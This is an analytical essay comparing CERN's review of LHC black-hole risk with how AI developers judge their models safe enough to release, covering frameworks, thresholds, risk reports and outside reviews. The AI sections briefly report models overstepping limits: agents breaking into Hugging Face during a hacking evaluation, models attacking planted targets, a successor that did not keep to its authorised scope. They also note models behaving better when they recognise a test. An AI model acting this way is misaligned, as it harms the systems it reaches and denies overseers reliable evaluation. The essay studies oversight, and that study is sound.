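Johnson placed all five members of the LSAG in CERN's theory division, but one of them, Igor Tkachev, had his permanent address in Moscow. The mistake is understandable, because the title page of the June 2008 report by Ellis and colleagues lists all five names above the division's address and gives Tkachev's Moscow address only in a note. Johnson noticed that the September version dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation, but he pointed to another 2008 paper that still listed him there. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) counted one outsider. Having one outside member did not make the group independent of CERN, and CERN never presented it as independent.

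Steven Giddings, the outside co-author of the black-hole paper, also had a tie to CERN. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN approved him for a visiting position in 2006, and he held it in 2009. He was not on CERN's staff while he worked on the paper, but he could expect to take up the visiting position afterwards.

Johnson's complaint about everyone else is harder to answer. CERN claims that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research. Johnson also cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and described a close community in which those who didn't know each other well wanted to. Michael Peskin of Stanford unintentionally gave an example in his commentary for APS Physics. To show that no real theory led to the black-hole disaster, he pointed out that his well-informed colleagues were all planning sabbaticals at CERN. Their plans are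 decent evidence that they weren't frightened, but they also show that many possible reviewers hoped to work there.

Particle physicists also had a reason to support one another. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine in Texas, after spending $2 billion on it. Johnson quotes Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole paper, as saying in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". A physicist who believed that would hesitate to give them a reason. But the remark also weakens Johnson's case, because if the governments did want to close CERN, their delegates on the Council had little motive to ignore a real danger.

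CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, answered Johnson by telling Cartlidge that the Council had to endorse all of CERN's operations, that the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) consisted of scientists from outside CERN, and that the LSAG study had gone through peer review. The Council was the weakest of these checks on the LSAG, because it only took note of the safety conclusion and never voted on it.

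The SPC's review is better evidence of independence. Its mandate came from the President of the Council, not from the managers who had commissioned the report, and its members did not depend on those managers for their jobs. Most were still from the same field, however, and by Johnson's account they received the documents in May 2008, less than seven weeks before the committee met in mid-June. John Ellis, a member of the LSAG, later recalled that the SPC told both groups of authors they had done a "fantastic job".

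CERN had less control over the anonymous journal referees. The black-hole paper was also easier to review independently because much of it is about white dwarfs and neutron stars, and astrophysicists who don't rely on the LHC can find mistakes in that material.

Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker, who reached the same conclusion in their own analysis, worked at the university in Frankfurt. They said openly that they wanted to calm public alarm. Johnson emphasizes their acknowledgements, which thanked Mangano for "fruitful discussions and his helpful comments" but merely acknowledged a discussion with the critic Rainer Plaga. The difference suggests that they felt closer to Mangano's side. Still, they had talked to both sides, which most endorsers of the LSAG report could not say.

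CERN got checks from people it didn't employ, but very few from people outside the physics community, and none of the reviewers it named was a risk specialist.

### Was the conclusion fixed in advance?

Johnson also found it suspicious that the argument about black holes kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. Ellis seemed to prove him right in 2010, when he told Cartlidge that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

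Ellis explained that whenever somebody thought of a new way an accelerator could be dangerous, it was interesting to work out why it wasn't, but the answer always came back to cosmic rays. He added that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. In other words, he thought the evidence had settled the question of safety before the reviews began, and that their purpose was to show this to everyone else.

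That differs from deciding to reach a certain answer whatever the evidence. But the distinction might not reassure a worried member of the public much, and Ellis's reason is also too simple.

Giddings and Mangano's work could have failed to rule out a danger, whatever Ellis expected of it. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth could not rule out a danger from neutral black holes, so they needed evidence from white dwarfs. If every known white dwarf had turned out to have a strong magnetic field, their safety argument would have had a gap in scenarios with five or six dimensions.

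Johnson has better evidence in the way the wording hardened. In *The Black Hole Case* he follows the black-hole conclusion up through CERN:

| Who | How they described the danger from black holes |
|---|---|
| Giddings and Mangano | No risk "of any significance whatsoever" |
| LSAG | "No conceivable danger" |
| SPC | LSAG's work was "proof", "excluding any possibility" of danger |

The SPC also called the astronomical data "irrefutable", where Giddings and Mangano had called it "solid". Reviewers usually tone down the claims they review, but the SPC strengthened this one without adding any evidence.

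Some of Johnson's other examples are mistaken. He says the SPC was wrong to mention the Sun, because Giddings and Mangano relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars. They relied on those stars for neutral black holes, but they also used the Sun for charged ones, which it can stop. He also accuses the LSAG of treating the Earth's survival as enough to rule out any danger. But Ellis and colleagues warned in their introduction that cosmic rays and accelerators produce particles with different velocities, so the two cases "are not directly comparable".

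### Why CERN would not give a probability

According to Johnson, CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster scenarios was zero rather than very small.

Engelen explained this using the example of a pen. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that a pen will fall through a table, but nobody has ever seen it happen. He feared that the public would misunderstand a scientist who said the chance was "not identical to zero". Johnson replies that no critic was worried about this kind of chance, which applies to everything, including cigarettes turning into dynamite. They were worried that the LHC might make black holes for specific physical reasons and that nobody could rule out the consequences. Johnson is right that Engelen's example doesn't address their concern.

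CERN's physicists had learned from RHIC that people easily mistake an upper limit on risk for an estimate. In 1999 three theorists at CERN calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. The true risk could have been zero. The astronomer Martin Rees later gave the same figure. Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues that he was keeping the statement in his mail in case the issue came up again.

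At the same talk, an audience member praised Ellis for "very wisely" not saying the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The questioner saw that critics could multiply any stated probability of disaster by the loss of the whole Earth, and the LHC would then seem not worth the risk, however small the probability was.

Mangano did offer a number in a talk at Oxford. He put the chance that a suitable white dwarf would have survived, if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson objects that a figure like this holds only if the argument behind it is sound, a point he takes from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The full probability has two parts:

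P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Because the first part is only 10⁻⁴⁰, almost all the remaining risk is in the second. Nobody can measure how likely the safety argument is to be flawed, so Johnson uses error rates from elsewhere. One study found that as many as one in 100 life-science articles might contain errors serious enough for retraction, and another found flawed statistics in about one in ten articles in two leading journals. He could also have cited the LHC itself, where a magnet unit blew apart in a 2007 test because of a simple imbalance of forces that the designers and four engineering reviews had failed to catch.

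This is a good reason to ignore the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate, but not to believe that the LHC had a one-in-100 chance of destroying the Earth. Even if the white-dwarf argument were flawed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and a black hole that lost its charge without evaporating. Johnson accepts that a mistaken safety assessment wouldn't make the LHC dangerous, but neither he nor CERN had a figure for the risk if the assessment were wrong.

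### How small a risk is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, complained that physicists had called their limits on the RHIC risk reassuring without asking what limit would be low enough. He thought that someone should have settled that question before anyone calculated a risk.

He started with the one-in-50-million figure. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, it allows for an average of 120 deaths:

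2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a gamble with the same average death toll should be at least as unacceptable, since people generally prefer to avoid risk. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the three CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

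The theorists had also claimed that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if the risk of each were at the limit of one in 50 million, a disaster at some point would be likely. The four physicists who reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they described a limit of one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised the experiment on the basis of the first version. The four physicists still believed that theory alone ruled out a disaster, and Kent did not dispute that in his paper.

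For a better standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of events that would typically kill fewer than ten people at one in a million a year. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count as well. Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, compared the risk to a large asteroid strike and suggested 10⁻¹² a year. The two critics' limits could therefore differ by a factor of ten billion, which supports Kent's view that people needed to debate the limit in advance.

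Kent wrote before either LHC report, and his calculations do not apply to them directly because the LSAG gave no overall probability to multiply. His main objection still applies, because CERN never announced what level of risk would have stopped the LHC. Kent also wanted independent experts to assess an experiment before anyone built it, but CERN published its first safety report more than eight years after the member states had approved the machine. He thanked CERN for financial support during his work on the paper, so a tie to the laboratory did not stop everyone from criticising it.

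### A team to argue for danger

Calogero (2000), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, accepted that the people who know most about an experiment are often the keenest to see its results, so he proposed forming two teams of these experts. A "blue team" would assess the risk as objectively as it could, while a "red team" would try hard to prove that the experiment was dangerous, using only sound science. The blue team could then reply that the red team had relied on too many far-fetched assumptions, and the decision-makers could follow the debate.

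Calogero understood that planners of nuclear power stations already did something like this, with the builders organising one team and the licensing authorities the other. He thought the method would also make it less likely that everyone would overlook a danger. All the RHIC studies looked to him like the work of blue teams. He had the impression that many of his colleagues cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively, though he wasn't seriously worried about the experiments himself.

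Calogero's own paper is a good example of why a red team is useful. He wrote that simple calculations "definitely exclude" any danger from black holes, but within about a year theorists had shown that the LHC might produce them if space has extra dimensions. Calogero was looking for weaknesses in the safety case and still missed the one that later took up most of CERN's effort. A team assigned to attack the claim about black holes might have found that weakness sooner.

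CERN did not appoint a red team. The SPC assessed the LSAG's safety case, but nobody asked it to make the opposing case. Outsiders did so on their own initiative. The most capable of them was Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked as a German civil servant and wrote in his own time.

Plaga posted his paper in August 2008, seven weeks after CERN published the safety documents. He called the work of Giddings and Mangano "excellent" but argued that it left some risk. *The Black Hole Case* describes two arguments he made. First, he took a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which black holes evaporate very slowly, and calculated that one might grow quickly and release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. It might do this on Earth without having the same effect on a white dwarf, so the survival of white dwarfs would not rule out the danger. Second, he questioned the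 minimum size that Giddings and Mangano had assumed for a black hole, because smaller ones might pass through the stars. Plaga suggested raising the LHC's energy in small steps, and did not ask CERN to abandon it.

Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes*. They said that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently and that his scenario was implausible, and they accused him of misquoting them. The misquotation was a missing "or", which Johnson reasonably calls insignificant. They gave two of their scientific objections one sentence each and promised to explain them further later. Johnson says they did not respond to the argument about size. In September Plaga denied the inconsistency, and Giddings and Mangano had not replied again by the end of 2009.

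A better answer to Plaga's main argument came from Casadio and Harms, whose model he had used. In January 2009 they and Sergio Fabi posted a paper arguing that black holes in this kind of model would not grow catastrophically at the LHC. The three worked in Bologna and Alabama, not at CERN. *Physical Review D* accepted their paper that August, after the LHC's first beams but before its first collisions.

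The public exchange did some of what Calogero wanted. Plaga could read the full argument, find what he thought was a gap, and get specialists to examine it. But he had no budget and no official role, and nobody had to answer his last point before the machine started. It also didn't help that Ellis called the LHC's opponents "nuts" and another CERN physicist called them "crazy people".

### What the courts decided

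Some opponents wanted a judge to settle the matter. Walter Wagner had already gone to court over RHIC. Cartlidge recounts that a California court dismissed his suit because the laboratory was in New York, and that a New York court dismissed another because the California case was still active.

Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii over the LHC against CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built some of the magnets. One of the plaintiffs told the *New York Times* that he was focusing on the American parties and didn't know whether CERN would show up, according to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*. The plaintiffs claimed that the US government should have carried out an environmental study with time for public comment and had ignored the European Union's precautionary principle.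 Tan, an editor at an American law journal, notes that the government questioned whether Sancho was entitled to sue and whether the court could hear the case.

A US judge dismissed one suit in 2008, ruling that American money and participation were not enough to bring the LHC under the environmental law the plaintiffs had used. A Swiss suit failed because CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused a request to halt the start-up. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) says the actions failed over jurisdiction, not over the science or the safety issues. At the start of February 2010, Cartlidge reported that no court had yet ruled on the merits.

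Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest later that month, when a woman complained that the German government should act against the experiments. The court declined to take up her complaint because she had not coherently explained how they could cause the disaster she feared, so it did not test CERN's argument that the experiments were safe.

Johnson thinks courts could do more without pretending to understand the physics. A judge could ask how much the experts have at stake, how their community treats dissent, and how long and complicated the safety argument is, since a long chain of assumptions leaves more room for bias than a simple calculation. Ellis told Cartlidge that he didn't see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on an LHC experiment, feared that a persuasive speaker could defeat a good scientific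 argument in an American courtroom.

Both have a point, since Johnson's questions could lead a judge to distrust a sound argument just because the people who made it had a stake in the outcome. The questions would be more useful for deciding when to order another review by different people. In CERN's member states, though, its immunity was an obstacle even to such an order, and the power to demand another review stayed with the Council.

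## How does an AI developer decide that its own model is safe enough?

CERN's Council could ask people outside the management for a second opinion, and it did. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on most safety assessments, and the board usually becomes involved afterwards.

### Who tests, who reviews and who signs

Anthropic has set out its procedure in the most detail. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's own specialists assess its models and draft the risk report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and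 whether the company can go ahead with its plans to develop or release models.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after its two approvers have signed off. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much of the same danger. The exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

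Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes risk reports, and its policy requires less between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis if it judges the new model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. The officer also interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive both judge models against the policy and propose changes to it. The board approves these changes after consulting the Trust.

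Employees provide some check on the company's decisions. At least 200 of them must receive the full risk report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. If a report concerns the officer, it can go to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send the Safety Advisory Group reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision, so it formally has the kind of power over a release that CERN's Council had over the LHC.

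Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds, and a corporate governance body has to find that case adequate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the company has written down less about who decides and who checks their decisions. Google DeepMind scored 12% for risk governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI.

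### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the next level of safeguards in place. But if Anthropic couldn't introduce those safeguards immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime, and it would have decided for itself what was acceptable.

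Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

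An AI developer can argue that pausing would achieve little because a competitor would soon release a comparable model. CERN never had to consider this argument, since nobody else was about to start a comparable collider. The argument has some force for AI, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

Anthropic now promises delays in two cases, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, all the competitors with such models have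 strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it can match them. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

Anthropic says none of its released models is that capable, so neither promise seems to require a delay at present. It kept some unconditional commitments, such as maintaining at least its current protections against the misuse of models for biological weapons. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Critics of the change would say that Anthropic was always free to pause, and that the old pledge was valuable because it left less of that decision to Anthropic's discretion.

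### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

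Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

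Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could take over the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control.

These are fairly direct measurements, because an attack either works or doesn't. But the threshold requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system, so somebody had to judge that Astra would do as well on others. This judgment is less suspect because it led to extra safeguards and delays for OpenAI, although a company may also want people to know how powerful its model is.

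Before it could release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other software to catch some of what the model lets through, and it makes the model more cautious with accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

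OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. During a recent hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and set up tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

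None of these results settles whether Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI's announcement contains no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have held Astra back if the model had refused only 85% of the hacking requests. OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. It did not name anyone who made the decision or mention a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group.

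OpenAI decided to release Astra but restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's need for stronger safeguards during training to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had earlier paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and it restarted a larger run for future versions on 28 August.

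The framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but OpenAI only found out that Astra might be Critical by testing a model it had already built. So some of Astra's training must have taken place under weaker controls than the company later wanted.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor. Reuters reported in late September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

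Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to keep to its authorised scope. A newer version of a model can evidently do worse, so a developer can't assume that one version's safety results will apply to the next.

The decision is also the best evidence here that a company's internal process can stop a planned release. If OpenAI had published in advance how reliable a model must be, outsiders could check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short and by how much the first Astra had passed the same test.

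### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

CB-2 covers new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it instead of that specialist at every step from designing the weapon to spreading it.

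Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the company will "treat" the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic based the CB-2 decision on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to be below CB-2 three weeks earlier because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 performed only slightly differently in the tests and had not improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic concluded that it was also below CB-2.

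The test scores are measurements, but Anthropic had to judge which weaknesses were serious enough to disqualify a model and whether a determined team could work around them. Because Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, any mistake about Mythos 5.1 probably affects the assessment of Opus 5.5 too.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, had already assessed the public evidence for the earlier decision and pointed out that Anthropic depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task from May. Tests with human participants can be more realistic, but they are hard to repeat in full for every new model, which makes it tempting to compare the new model with the last one instead.

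Anthropic had also redefined the CB-2 threshold that spring, in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May. Two days later, the company reported in Claude Opus 4.8's system card that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change made the threshold harder to reach, and that readers therefore can't tell whether Opus 4.8 had reached the old threshold.

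The new definition may well be better. Anthropic said it wanted to track the actual threat more closely, and correcting a badly worded threshold is reasonable. But the timing may raise suspicion, which a company could try to avoid by reporting its result under both definitions.

The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to pin down. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It based its conclusion about Opus 5.5 on the findings that the model was still far from being able to replace the company's researchers and that internal measurements did not show that AI had caused a lasting doubling of the pace of development.

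When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on computer security tasks without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it anyway, with a temporarily wider safety margin in the software that blocks hacking requests, and with the biological safeguards it already used for two other models. So the release depended on the safeguards around the model as well as on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and Frontier Design, both outside organisations, tested the model before release, but Anthropic made the decision.

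### How much the frameworks commit the companies to

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, tried to find out how much a reader could predict from the frameworks alone. They assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had defined the most risk it would accept. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

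The overall score averages four equally weighted parts. The table shows this score next to the one for governance, the part that covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
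| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could do much better using practices that already exist.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it is about a third as safe as it should be. A careful company would do badly if its document was vague, and a company that scored well could still break its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The grades also involve some personal judgment, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the old pledge to pause, so the score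 doesn't describe the current policy.

Still, the marks were lowest for defining how much risk a company would tolerate, with every company below 25%. This is a real problem, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Adrian Kent had complained of the same gap in the RHIC studies. Unlike CERN, AI developers have described in advance some findings that would make them change their plans. But they can change those descriptions. xAI published specific thresholds in a draft framework, then released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them. The following month, it published a final version without those thresholds.

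The companies scored almost zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had identified. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and her colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, objects that the frameworks do not estimate the total risk. Under a framework, the developer typically checks one danger at a time to see whether the model has crossed a threshold. This can hide how small risks add up. If five independent dangers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5%, even if the developer had judged each danger acceptable by itself.

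Anthropic's risk reports partly meet this kind of objection, since they have to cover the overall risk. But the Opus 5.5 system card describes the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models only as "low", which readers can't combine with other risks to calculate a total. CERN didn't publish a total either, but it claimed that there was no danger. No developer claims this about its most capable models.

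### Why developers do the judging themselves

Developers have good practical reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff can test a model during training and can test versions without the usual safeguards, which show more clearly what the model can do. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access. The staff also know how to get the best performance out of a new model, and a tester who doesn't may underestimate the danger.

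Expertise is hard to find outside the companies that develop the models. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of outside review it wants for its risk reports. Speed is also a problem, because an outside body that took months over a review would still be working on one model when the next came out. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed so often that it was impractical for its board to approve them beforehand.

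Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish or commercially valuable. OpenAI couldn't safely publish the two previously unknown V8 flaws until somebody fixed them. Anthropic lists trade secrets and public safety among its reasons for removing material from published risk reports. Since July it has also allowed itself to withhold some material from most of its own staff.

These reasons explain why a company's employees should run many of the tests, but they are weaker reasons for letting its chief executive decide how much risk other people should bear. CERN's theorists also knew their subject better than most outsiders, and the Council still asked another group to review their report. Anthropic seems to agree that outsiders should eventually make the decision. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe,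 and whether those arguments are good enough.

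## What do published risk reports show, and who checks the rest?

Until third parties make those decisions, the public has to rely on what the companies publish and on the few outsiders they allow to see more. Anthropic's risk reports are probably the most developed attempt so far to write down the whole argument. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, compared with 123 for CERN's case for the LHC. Unlike CERN, Anthropic removed parts of its report before publishing it.

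### What Anthropic claimed in August

Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026 and assesses four kinds of danger. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), the company sets out what its models can do, how they behave and what safeguards are in place for each danger, then judges the overall risk. A model capable of great harm might still be safe if it shows no tendency to cause it, or if the safeguards would stop it. As models become more capable, Anthropic has to rely more on their behaviour and on its safeguards.

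Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of the four dangers, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for computer security specialists. The rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less sure of that rating. Its models now do so well on the best tests that the tests can't measure further improvement.

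The other rating to rise was for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block requests for help with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the report's figures that roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations later without going back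 to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But when it released its February risk report, the classifiers were off and the company hadn't yet noticed. An outsider who read the full, unredacted report would probably have missed the problem too, because finding it required looking at the systems themselves.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. At CERN, the President of the Council requested a second opinion, whereas the outside reviews of Anthropic's reports happened mostly at Anthropic's invitation.

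### METR's reviews

METR first reviewed one of these documents in October 2025. The document was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm a model might do by working against its developer or users. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's alignment work, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025). The draft review was useful because an outsider may not know which parts of an argument the company's staff have already questioned.

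In March 2026, METR published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found some of the reasoning less convincing. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

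METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to use, but it did not exist on the day of release. CERN's physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions before they switched on the LHC, while a new model has no comparable record until people begin to use it.

Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report during the review. METR reviewed both versions and recommended its review of the original. In May, METR (2026) similarly published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Readers can therefore compare METR's opinion before and after the changes, whereas CERN's Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) left no such record.

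METR went further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR can afford to work this way because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as it announced in August, but it still needs a company's permission to work inside it.

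METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

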